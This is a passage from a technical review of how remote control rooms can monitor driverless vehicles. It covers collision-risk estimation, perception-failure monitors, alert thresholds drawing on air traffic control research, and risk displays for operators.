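An older approach, *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), estimated how often a car would crash under its current conditions. It did not look for a particular missed object. It used a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of safety engineering, which traces each threat, such as a slow vehicle in the lane, through the safeguards that might stop it from ending in a collision. Multiplying the rate of a threat by the chance that each safeguard fails gives the collision rate.

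Suppose a slow vehicle appears ahead twice a minute. The camera-based driving software slows the driverless vehicle in time in 90% of cases, and radar-based emergency braking prevents 80% of the remaining crashes. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04 a minute. If a blurred camera reduces the software's success to 50%, the collision rate rises to 0.2 a minute, even though the software has not detected anything new. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision in the next minute is 18%.

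Hartsell and colleagues ran hundreds of simulations in CARLA to estimate how blur, blocked cameras, unusual brightness and rain affected each safeguard. They then compared the collision rates their system predicted with the collisions in 608 further simulated drives. The predictions fitted the results better than a single fixed rate did, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (closer to zero is better), even though the researchers had calculated the fixed rate from those same results. The system overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision a minute. The cars crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, so the test gives little evidence of how well the system would predict the much lower rates of commercial vehicles.

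A control room could use this kind of estimate to identify vehicles that have a dirty camera or are driving in heavy rain, but an operator could not use it to detect a pedestrian in front of one of them.

### Predicting missed objects

Newer monitors try to detect when the vehicle's software has missed something. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor uses patterns in a lidar detector's internal activity over four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed any road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame.

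When set to catch 95% of the frames in which the detector had missed a road user, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the frames in which it had missed none. The detector had missed a road user in about 15% of the test frames. An alarm at this setting would raise the chance of a miss from 15% to only 18%, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining the monitor with other evidence rather than using it as an alarm on its own.

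Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, got better results by comparing a camera detector's internal data with those of DINO, a separately trained, general-purpose vision model. A mismatch between the two suggests that the detector has missed a person. When the method was set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the share of people detected in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. In images with bad weather, it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

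Those tests used everyday photographs, not driving recordings. Rejecting an image also doesn't protect the people in it, so the car needs another response. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that it perform a minimal risk manoeuvre or ask a human operator. The operator would have to search the whole image, because neither this monitor nor Yatbaz and colleagues' shows where the missing person might be. The depth comparison in *FuzzRisk* produces a location, which makes it easier to turn into a useful alert.

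Access to a network's internal data may add little to a monitor's ability to predict failures. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors that predict when a planner called VAD will produce a path more than two metres, on average, from the one actually driven. A monitor using VAD's internal data had an AUROC of 0.868. One using only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal data did not clearly improve it. They found the same pattern for other kinds of failure, including passing too close to road users. A vehicle could easily send the motion, command and path data to the control room, but a monitor based on them may mostly be recognizing difficult manoeuvres, and it has no direct evidence of a pedestrian the software has missed.

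A system can also predict collisions without an object list. Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor (2017), in *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict them directly from camera video. In a simulation with two cars at a junction, the network was right at least 68% of the time in situations unlike those it had trained on. Such a network might respond to an object that the detector has missed, but the simulation was too simple to show whether it would do so in traffic.

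### Describing hazards in words

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could give an operator details that a risk figure omits. A description such as "Person behind the van, may step out" is more useful than a higher number because it shows the operator where to look. Descriptions could also cover hazards that a detector has no category for, such as smoke or a fallen cable.

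*Vision and Language* (2026) used a model to compare video frames with written descriptions of hazards. The model gave fewer false alarms when each type of hazard had its own description than when the only description was the word "hazard". It worked best for hazards that change the whole scene, such as poor visibility, and was unreliable for small or brief ones, such as flashing emergency lights. A distant pedestrian is also small in the image, so this method would be a poor safeguard against the failure at the crossing. Models that answer questions about a whole video may do better.

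A model that reports everything unusual would also distract the operator. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) tests whether models can tell real dangers from harmless anomalies, and gives the example of a rescuer who mistakes a red costume for blood and overlooks a hazard nearby. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) is a fuller test that uses road scenes from Bangladesh. The model has to name the main hazard, decide whether it is immediate or only potential, rate its severity and recommend a response. A remote operator would need most of the same information.

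In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues, 2026), a model marked hazards found by a robot in a simulated disaster area. People viewing the scene in virtual reality preferred the marked version and rated it clear and useful. Preference is weak evidence that a safety display works, because people may like labels that are wrong or incomplete.

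A 20-word description also takes five seconds to read at four words a second, so written descriptions suit a stopped vehicle waiting for approval better than an imminent collision. For a moving vehicle, a two-word label next to the object would be more practical.

### When the monitor and the driving software fail together

A monitor is useful only if it works when the driving software fails, but a monitor that shares a sensor with the software loses the same information when that sensor is dazzled, dirty or blocked. Both methods in *FuzzRisk* use the same camera image, so neither can find a pedestrian hidden by glare.

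Even when a vehicle uses several networks, they can all miss the same danger. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a road test at 25 mph in which all the detection models initially missed a stop sign. Because the models agreed, a monitor that checks for disagreement would have found nothing wrong. They became confident about the sign only when the car was closer.

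Shared training data can cause a similar problem. If the recordings contain few wheelchair users, two networks trained on them may both fail to recognize one. RiskMonitor also learned from the planners' mistakes on the same 700 scenes that the planners had trained on. A planner may make different mistakes on unfamiliar roads, and the researchers found that the internal data differed markedly between scenes. DINO's separate training reduces this dependence, but the improvement in bad weather was small.

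Hartsell and colleagues' formula assumes that no two safeguards share a cause of failure, which makes the risk look too low when they do. In the earlier example, the formula gives a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) that the driving software and the emergency braking both fail. If half of the software's failures had a cause that also disabled the braking, both would fail in at least 5% of cases. The formula can allow for a shared cause that the car measures, such as rain, but not for one that nobody has thought to include.

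A separate sensor offers better protection. The emergency braking in Hartsell and colleagues' simulation used radar, which kept working when the cameras were blurred, although heavy rain weakened it. Engineers can test how independent a monitor is by collecting cases in which the main detector missed a person and counting how often the monitor missed that person too. The monitor's average accuracy is not enough to show this, because the main detector finds most of the objects in an ordinary test.

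### The operator's view as a second check

An operator watching the video can judge the scene partly independently of the vehicle's software. Both rely on the vehicle's cameras, so darkness, glare and dirt affect both, and compression may remove details from the operator's video that the software can use. But a person does not depend on the detector's training data, and would recognize a cow or a wheelchair user at once in a clear picture.

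This check works only while someone is watching the feed, and most remote staff connect only when they receive a request. An operator who opened the feed because of an alarm would probably be too late to help the pedestrian in the lane.

The check is more realistic when a stopped vehicle asks for approval to move, because the operator has time to compare the video with the bird's-eye view and look for anyone missing from the latter. The display can make this easier by showing the two side by side from the same angle and by marking any shape that a second detection method has found but the main detector has not. An operator who finds a missing person should be able to withhold approval and mark the place as occupied.

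The display can also weaken the operator's check. An operator who sees "1% within 3 s" may search the video less carefully, and boxes around detected objects may draw attention away from undetected ones. This possibility needs testing with operators. The label "1% for detected objects" would be safer, with a separate warning when a camera is dirty or monitoring software detects a possible miss. Even a careful operator can be wrong, as Waymo's school-bus incident showed, so the operator's approval should not switch off the vehicle's other safeguards.

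## Setting the level of risk that triggers an alert

Collision probability varies continuously, but an alert is either on or off, so someone has to choose the level of risk that triggers it. Setting the level too low constantly interrupts the operator, usually when there is no real danger, while setting it too high lets some real dangers pass without an alert.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes this choice with four outcomes. When a danger is present, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When there is no danger, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

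Suppose a display alerts the operator whenever the collision probability passes 5%. Lowering the threshold to 2% would turn some misses into hits, but also some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it to 10% would do the reverse. To get more hits without more false alarms, engineers have to improve the system's sensitivity, which is how well its probabilities separate dangerous moments from harmless ones. A better sensor or a more accurate forecast can do this.

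The four outcomes leave out timing, so *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adds two more. A "hit but late" is a correct alert that leaves too little time to respond. A "false alert but early" comes from deciding too soon, for example when two aircraft are heading for the same point but one will turn away in 12 seconds. Looking further ahead reduces late hits but increases early false alerts.

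Engineers should count a correct alert as a miss if it comes too late for the remote operator to use. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reports that FAA engineers did this when they tested software that predicts conflicts between aircraft.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 short intervals of driving are dangerous. An alarm catches 95% of the dangerous intervals and wrongly sounds in 1% of the others. It produces 9 or 10 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value:

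*PPV* = *hb* ÷ (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the base rate, the share of intervals that are dangerous. Catching every danger would raise the value only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that collisions are so rare that even a driver alarm with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate would mostly sound when no collision was coming.

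Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also reduces hits. The table shows how many hits the alarm in the example would lose, assuming the scores for harmless and dangerous intervals follow bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Hits, out of 10 dangers | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
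| 0.1% | 100 | 8.1 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6.0 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 3.8 | 79% |

If engineers set the threshold high enough that half of this detector's alerts are real, it misses almost half of the dangers. To catch 95% of dangers while keeping half of the alerts real, they would have to increase the distance between the centres of the two curves from 4.0 to 5.4 standard deviations.

If each interval lasts three seconds, 100,000 intervals amount to 83 hours of driving, and a 1% false-alarm rate means 12 false alarms per vehicle per hour. An agent responsible for 43 vehicles, roughly Waymo's reported ratio, would get one every seven seconds. Mutzenich's participants needed 5.81 seconds to judge a scene, and at that speed an agent would spend 50 minutes of every hour checking false alarms. The agent would have fewer separate interruptions if one cause set off the alarm in several intervals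 in a row.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The alarm in the example is right in 99% of intervals, although fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Rein and colleagues found a similar gap for the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead which aircraft will come too close. With the best settings tested on recorded Washington traffic, the probe was right about 96% of aircraft pairs. Many of these were pairs that it correctly did not flag and that would never have worried a controller. When all correctly unflagged pairs were excluded, the figure was 19%. These settings cut false alarms from about nine per correct alert to four. The engineers had shifted flights in time to create enough conflicts, so these percentages may not hold in real traffic.

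Designers can raise the positive predictive value by alerting operators to something more common than a collision. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a review of car warning systems that recommends this, for example by warning when vehicles lose safe separation. If 100 in every 100,000 intervals warranted a check, about 9% of alerts would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates. Designers would then have to label the alert "check this car" rather than "collision imminent".

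### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic control is the best-documented case of people responding to collision alerts from a distance. In US en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, software called Conflict Alert uses each aircraft's speed and heading to project its position two to three minutes ahead. If it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, their labels flash on the controller's screen.

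The FAA asked for Allendoerfer and colleagues' study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. Federal accident investigators had also examined 11 accidents since 2002 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly.

Allendoerfer and colleagues compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. Controllers made no response to 62% of the alerts in en-route centres and 44% of those in terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. When they did respond, they had acted before the alert in 67% of cases. When the alert came first, they typically waited more than a minute before contacting the pilot. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the alerts were unnecessary, because controllers either did nothing or had already acted.

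Many of these alerts concerned real conflicts that a controller was already resolving, so 87% is not the rate of false alerts. About half of the aircraft in the en-route alerts were on military, training or other special flights, which often fly close together by arrangement. No alert in the sample led to an official error in keeping aircraft apart, so the study could not show whether frequent alerts made controllers overlook a genuine danger.

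In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this more directly, using aircraft tracks from around 495 conflict alerts to work out which alerts were true and how controllers had responded. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. If false alerts caused a "cry wolf" effect, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should have ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. These controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on a nearly identical sample from five facilities, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) also found that higher false-alert rates were not associated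 with more losses of separation.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert software needed no substantial change, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues had urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. The 2009 evidence is stronger on whether controllers stop responding, because it separates true alerts from false ones. But it compares only five facilities, which may also have differed in other ways, such as traffic and staffing.

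The result may also not apply to remote operators. Controllers watch their traffic continuously and often spot a conflict before the software does, whereas a remote operator who waits for requests would depend on the alert to notice the danger. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also true, compared with fewer than 1% in the driving example.

False alerts were far more common in the system examined in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024). Three experienced controllers reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from West African upper airspace in 2023, and only two were valid. In 229 cases, the software had compared an aircraft with a duplicate of itself, because two tracking systems put it in slightly different places.

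Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers: 73% said the false alerts increased their workload, 38% said the alerts reduced their situation awareness, and 27% said they switched the alerts off. There was only about one alert a day, so even infrequent alerts can be a burden when nearly all are false. The study recorded no incidents, perhaps because the controllers had other, more accurate warnings. It included only two valid alerts, too few to test how controllers respond to real ones.

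### Ignoring, obeying and checking alerts

People comply with an alerting system when they act on its alerts, and rely on it when they carry on with other work because it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that false alarms reduce compliance, whereas misses reduce reliance. An operator whose display has missed several pedestrians may start searching the video feeds, which leaves less time for requests.

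Some professionals do stop complying with alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a hospital study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. They also describe an accident investigation that found someone at an air traffic facility had muted a warning speaker with paper and masking tape.

Operators can also comply too readily. A remote operator who obeys a false alarm without checking it might stop a robotaxi in a live lane. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. On average, they obeyed 44% of alarms without checking them. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were real, they blindly obeyed about 7 points more of the alarms and checked about 5 points fewer. When fewer than roughly 70% of alarms were real, they checked alarms more often than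 they blindly obeyed them, although the data on checking came from only three publications.

Schuler also describes people who obey alarms about as often as the alarms are correct. This is a poor strategy when they cannot check whether an alarm is real. If 70% of alarms are real, someone who obeys every alarm makes the right choice 70% of the time, but someone who obeys a random 70% of them makes the right choice only 58% of the time.

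For cases where operators can check an alert, Schuler gives a rule proposed by his adviser, Jessie Yang. Let *M* be the extra loss from ignoring a real danger instead of acting on it, *F* the extra loss from acting on a false alarm instead of ignoring it, and *C* the loss from checking. Checking is best when the share of alerts that are real is between *C* ÷ *M* and 1 − *C* ÷ *F*. If *C* is 1, *F* is 20 and *M* is 1,000, checking is best when the share is between 0.1% and 95%.

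By this rule, even the alarm with fewer than 1% real alerts would be worth checking every time. But the rule assumes that a check always shows whether an alert is real and that a person can make any number of checks. An operator who gets an alert every seven seconds could not keep up. In Schuler's experiment with 125 students on a simulated drone mission, participants' behavior came closer to the rule with practice, but Schuler says that the rule needs more testing.

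### The proposed 70% limit

Researchers often cite 70% as the reliability below which an automated aid does more harm than good. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein and colleagues describe. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people working with and without an imperfect aid, based on whether the aid significantly helped or harmed performance. A line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

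Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of a score. The crossing point was 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them, there would have been no crossing point.

The 70% limit is also easy to misapply, because reliability in these reviews generally means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including decisions not to alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues compared the limit with their estimate that more than 80% of alerts were unnecessary, but that estimate covers only the alerts. At 99% reliability, the driving alarm in the example would meet the limit and still overwhelm its operator.

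Rein and colleagues found no clear link between the share of an aid's alerts that were real and how much the aid helped. In one experiment, an aid helped students search an artificial display even though only 23% of its alerts were real. In another, an aid whose alerts were real 56% of the time made students perform much worse in a flight task. A control room therefore can't use these reviews to set its limit and has to test alerts with its own operators and workload.

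### Graded alerts and snoozing

A system can also make its less certain alerts less intrusive. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose three levels for air traffic control:

- A notification, when a conflict is still some way off, adds slowly flashing red letters to the aircraft's label.
- An alert, when there is less time, makes the whole label red and adds a slow, low tone.
- An alarm, when the loss of separation is imminent, flashes quickly and sounds a fast, high tone.

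Most false alarms would then appear at the quietest level, and operators would rarely hear the loudest one. The levels could instead reflect likelihood rather than urgency. For a robotaxi, a 2% risk of collision within 20 seconds might change the colour of the vehicle's icon, while a 30% risk within 10 seconds might sound a tone.

The evidence for graded alerts is mixed. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite several experiments in which graded alerts reduced the harm from false alarms, especially under heavy workload. Colcombe's dissertation on conflict alerts, however, found that three-stage alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold. Aids with more false alarms made people worse at tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time. Sounds drew attention to the conflict quickly but made people worse at the other task. Designers should therefore reserve sound for alerts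 that justify dropping other work.

Operators also need a way to silence an alert they have already checked. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend a snooze function, which brings the alert back if it lasts too long or becomes more urgent. For example, a controller might silence an alert that predicts a conflict in 75 seconds. The alert would return if the conflict were still expected at 45 seconds. The controller could not silence alerts that already meet the stricter limit. A remote operator could use the same function for a robotaxi passing close to a parked lorry.

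Records of silenced alerts can show where the system is badly adjusted. In one recording, an air traffic controller told a pilot that a normal approach kept setting off low-altitude warnings because the altitude map was wrong, and that the map might never be fixed. For driverless vehicles, a cluster of silenced alerts at a depot might mean the system treats tightly parked cars as threats. Engineers could raise the threshold there, but they should keep an alarm for severe risks because people walk through depots.

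### Choosing the thresholds

The thresholds depend on the warning time, how much harm misses and interruptions cause, and the number of alerts that operators can handle. The example below uses invented values for that harm.

1. **Set the warning time.** An operator who needs 6.3 seconds to respond, for a car that takes 2.3 seconds to brake from 50 km/h, must get the alert at least 8.6 seconds before impact. Slower operators need more. Dangers that usually appear later than that should not set off an alarm in the control room.

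2. **Compare the cost of a miss with the cost of an interruption.** An alert is worth sending when the collision probability is above *C* ÷ (*M* × *s*), where *C* is the cost of an interruption, including any needless stop it causes, *M* is the cost of the collision, and *s* is the chance that a warned operator prevents it. If a collision costs 1,000 times as much as an interruption and the operator would prevent half of them, the threshold is 0.2%. If the operator would prevent only one in twenty, it is 2%. This calculation works only with well-calibrated probabilities.

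3. **Check the operators' capacity.** Engineers can replay recorded driving and count the alerts at the chosen threshold. If an operator can spend six minutes an hour on alerts and each takes 20 seconds, the limit is 18 an hour. With 43 vehicles, that is one alert per vehicle every 2.4 hours. In the base-rate example, an alarm that caught 95% of dangers would stay within this limit only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.025%, at which point 27% of alerts would be real. If there are too many alerts, the company can improve the detector, give each operator fewer vehicles, or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

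4. **Use a lower level for ranking than for alarms.** Sorting a list of vehicles by risk interrupts nobody, so the list can include risks far too small for an alarm. A control room might move a vehicle up its list at 0.2% and sound an alarm at 5%. The list helps only if someone has time to look at it, so it can't replace alarms for urgent dangers.

5. **Review the thresholds as the fleet changes.** Operators should be able to mark an alert as useful, false, late or already known. Engineers also have to search driving records for dangers that set off no alert, because operators can't report those. If better driving software halves the number of dangerous intervals, the share of real alerts also falls by almost half in the example, even though the detector is no worse.

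## Displaying risk around a single vehicle

When an operator turns to a vehicle after an alert, the screen has to show what the danger is. Designers can draw overlays, which are graphics on top of the video or the bird's-eye view, or put the information beside the picture.

| Display | What it lets an operator see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on objects | What the software has detected | How dangerous each object is |
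| Planned path | Where the software will drive next | When the vehicle will reach each point |
| Stopping zone or predictive corridor | Where the vehicle will be when a command arrives, and where it can stop | Where other road users will be by then |
| Heat map | Which parts of the road carry more risk | Which object causes the risk |
| Number or gauge | Whether the risk is rising | Where the danger is |
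| Timeline | How soon a danger arrives or a gap closes | The layout of the scene |
| Text reason | Why the vehicle has stopped or what to check | Anything the software has misread |

Researchers have tested boxes, stopping zones and bird's-eye views with people acting as remote operators. Most of the evidence on gauges and timelines comes from studies of drivers.

### Boxes and markers on objects

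*Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience* (Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner, 2024) describes a study at Coburg University in Germany in which 37 people were asked to imagine driving a shuttle remotely. Each person watched fifteen 30-second street videos, nine of them with a hazard. The hazards were unmarked, had a box around them, or had a box and a warning sign.

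Participants found the task easier with boxes. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7, average difficulty fell from 2.74 without help to 2.18 with boxes and 2.17 with boxes and signs. Ratings of how critical the situations were stayed between 4.10 and 4.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants also identified slightly more hazards with the overlays, mainly objects suggesting that a child was nearby, such as a toy car between parked cars. Six people found the boxes on these objects misleading, and seven did not regard an empty pushchair or stationary bicycles as hazards. An operator may therefore need a short reason along with the box, such as "child may be nearby".

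The researchers recorded reaction times but did not analyse them in the paper, so the study does not show that boxes made anyone brake sooner. People may relax too much when a task is easier, so an easier task is not necessarily safer.

*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit for remote assistants. In an online experiment, 114 people watched animated videos of seven situations in which an automated vehicle had stopped. One group saw vehicles and pedestrians with boxes around them, another saw them coloured in completely, a third saw both, and a fourth saw plain video.

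Average ratings for understanding and predicting the system ranged only from 3.08 to 3.18 out of 5. Self-rated situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the seven situations, and neither did overall trust. Complacency, meaning a relaxed attitude towards supervising the system, differed slightly. It was highest with coloured objects (3.14), followed by plain video (2.82) and boxes (2.75). No two groups differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so this is only weak evidence that colouring might encourage complacency.

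The two experiments' results are compatible because their designs differed. In Coburg, the researchers boxed hazards they had chosen themselves, whereas Brandt and colleagues marked vehicles and pedestrians in general. Marking the one object that matters helps the operator more than marking everything. Brandt and colleagues' animations also depicted perfect detection, so participants could not use a missing box to notice that the system had missed a pedestrian, which is one of the best reasons to show boxes.

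*How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* gives some support for selective marking. It reports two experiments on video with objects coloured by type. Colouring only selected types usually worked as well as a realistic view for perceiving hazards and understanding the scene, and sometimes worked better.

A marker can also point to something the software has misread. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a dissertation on remote-operation interfaces, describes software that labels every part of a camera image, generates a new image from the labels, and compares it with the original. A large difference in one area suggests that a label there is wrong, and the operator sees a warning symbol beside it. Fifteen people viewed a simulated junction blocked by roadworks, with and without the symbols. After seven seconds, they answered 40% of questions about the scene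 correctly with the symbols and 10% without. After ten seconds, the figures were 80% and about 38%.

These differences are large but may not hold for a larger group, because the results table lists only four or five values per condition for the situation-awareness questions. The experiment also fixed the viewing times in advance, so it could not show that the symbols shorten takeover time, although the dissertation concludes that they do.

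### Planned paths and predictive corridors

A remote assistant who approves a manoeuvre needs to see the planned path, because the vehicle will follow it. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of drivers in automated cars, displayed the path together with boxes around detected objects so that drivers could spot silent failures. A missing box around a pedestrian suggests that the software has not detected her. If she has a box but the planned path runs through her, this suggests that the software has detected her but the vehicle will not avoid her.

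*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an in-vehicle comparison in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust and showing other road users' predicted paths increased mental load. A remote display could therefore show predicted paths only for road users who might cross the vehicle's path.

Remote drivers see video with a delay, so the vehicle has already moved on from the position shown. Graf's predictive corridor draws two connected strips on the road, each as wide as the vehicle. The first, in blue, runs to the vehicle's predicted position after the delay. The second, in green, shows the path the vehicle would follow while braking to a stop if the connection failed. Earlier versions predicted the position from the vehicle's reported speed and turning rate, which are also out of date.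 Graf added the remote driver's current steering input, which reduced the average position error by 7.3% in a simulated lane change.

The stopping calculation allows 0.4 seconds for sending video and commands and 1.15 seconds for the operator and brakes to respond. At 15 km/h, the vehicle covers 6.5 metres in that time and needs another 1.4 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², for a total of about 8 metres. At 50 km/h, the total is 38 metres. Graf's printed braking formula, *v*² ÷ *a*, gives twice the usual braking distance, so the green strip may have been longer than necessary.

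Graf tested the corridor with 32 people in a driving simulator at up to 15 km/h, with a constant delay of 0.4 seconds. They made double lane changes between cones and emergency stops at a line, five times each with the corridor and five times without.

- On a standard workload questionnaire, participants reported 22.5% less workload with the corridor. The difference between forehead and nose temperature, which Graf used as a physical sign of mental effort, also changed less.
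- They hit 0.74 fewer cones per run on average, but still hit about six.
- They stayed 0.16 metres closer to the ideal path on the second lane change. The difference on the first was not significant.
- They stopped 0.56 metres further from the line.

Graf counts the longer stopping gap as a safety benefit, because people without the corridor stopped closer to the line with each attempt. The longer gap could also mean that people with the corridor stopped less precisely. The test showed whether people could position a slow vehicle among fixed objects, but the simulator had no moving traffic, so it did not show whether they could avoid a cyclist. The corridor would help a remote driver more than an assistant who cannot brake the vehicle directly.

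### Bird's-eye views and heat maps

A view from above makes distances easier to judge than a camera image, which compresses depth. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) tested this with a car-sized electric vehicle in a car park. Eighteen people, mostly students, drove it remotely round a 40-metre course of cones, parking in a bay, making a tight turn, weaving past obstacles and stopping at a line. Each person drove one lap with each of three views.

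The first of three views showed only camera images. The second showed raw lidar points, coloured by distance, from a viewpoint above and behind the vehicle. The third, called fusion, put front video beside a lidar view from directly overhead. All three included a path predicted from the steering angle.

| Average result | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
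| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Lap time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

The combined view was significantly more usable than either alternative, but its advantages in workload and lap time were significant only against lidar alone. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the views, despite the abstract's claim that the combined view "maximizes safety margins". The researchers removed about 7% of the measurements as outliers to keep extreme manoeuvres from skewing the results, but a safety test needs to include those manoeuvres because collisions are most likely during them.

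An earlier paper by Boker and Lanir, *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving*, compared a frontal view with two views from above. According to Kuczma and colleagues, the experiment had 150 online participants and found that the view from above sometimes made important features harder to detect. Kuczma and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the difference between driving a vehicle and passively watching one, but their best layout also kept the front video, which may matter just as much. A remote assistant mostly watches, so Boker and Lanir's finding still applies.

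Both results favour putting a bird's-eye view beside the video rather than in place of it, though operators may stop using the video anyway. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, showed experts in remote operation a reconstructed scene from a raised camera angle. All of them found it helpful, but one said that real lidar could not produce such a complete picture because objects block its beams. He also said that after his business unit introduced something similar, "the users stopped using the cameras". Those users could no longer notice a person whom the sensors or software had left out of the reconstruction. Raw lidar points are harder to read than models of cars and people, but they may show a person whom the detector has failed to recognize.

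A heat map colours the road by risk, either on the bird's-eye view, as LAVQA's red and green map does, or on the video. It is useful for choosing between areas, such as which side of an obstacle to pass. It is less useful when two risks overlap, because a red patch does not show whether the operator should watch a cyclist or the lorry behind her. On video, perspective also means that a dangerous area 50 metres away may cover only a few pixels while a harmless one near the bumper fills the foreground. Graf's software calculated a heat map of misread areas, but participants saw only the simpler warning symbols. No test described here shows that operators make better decisions with a heat map.

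### Gauges, timelines and written reasons

A number or gauge takes little space, but the operator has to look elsewhere to find the danger. *Continuous Visual Feedback of Risk for Haptic Lateral Assistance* (Sharma, Yasuda and Kuehner, 2023), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes the closest test of a continuous risk display, though it was for drivers. A simulated head-up display showed the car's bonnet with yellow and then red zones beside it. Risk rose from 0 at a caution line to 1 at a boundary the car should not cross, such as the road edge. In the paper's example, the line and the boundary were 1.5 metres apart, so a risk of 0.5 meant that the car was 0.75 metres from the boundary, not that it had a 50% chance of a collision.

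Fifteen people held a steering wheel while the simulated car drove itself and turned the wheel to guide them. Adding the display did not significantly change how useful or satisfying they found the system. When the researchers paused the video, participants correctly predicted the next picture on the display 72% of the time and the next movement of the wheel 95% of the time. They rated the display as more helpful in critical situations. Some found it distracting when it was always on and wanted it to appear only when there was a risk.

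Control rooms lack several of these conditions. The participants saw the road without network delay, watched one car from the start, and felt the wheel move as the picture changed. A remote assistant usually has no wheel, which may make a purely visual gauge harder to learn. Other touch signals might help, as Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* that people supervising automated ground vehicles and aircraft rated their awareness higher with touch cues than with visual cues alone, without reporting more workload.

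A timeline shows whether a danger is two seconds away or ten. Honda's Risk Maps are a more elaborate version, with the time ahead on one axis and the car's possible speeds on the other. Coloured patches mark the combinations of time and speed that would bring the car into conflict with another vehicle, so a line that avoids them is a safe speed plan. *Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps* (Puphal, Flade and colleagues, 2023) describes a test car that used the software to advise its driver when to change lanes. The test demonstrated the technology but did not compare drivers with and without the graph.

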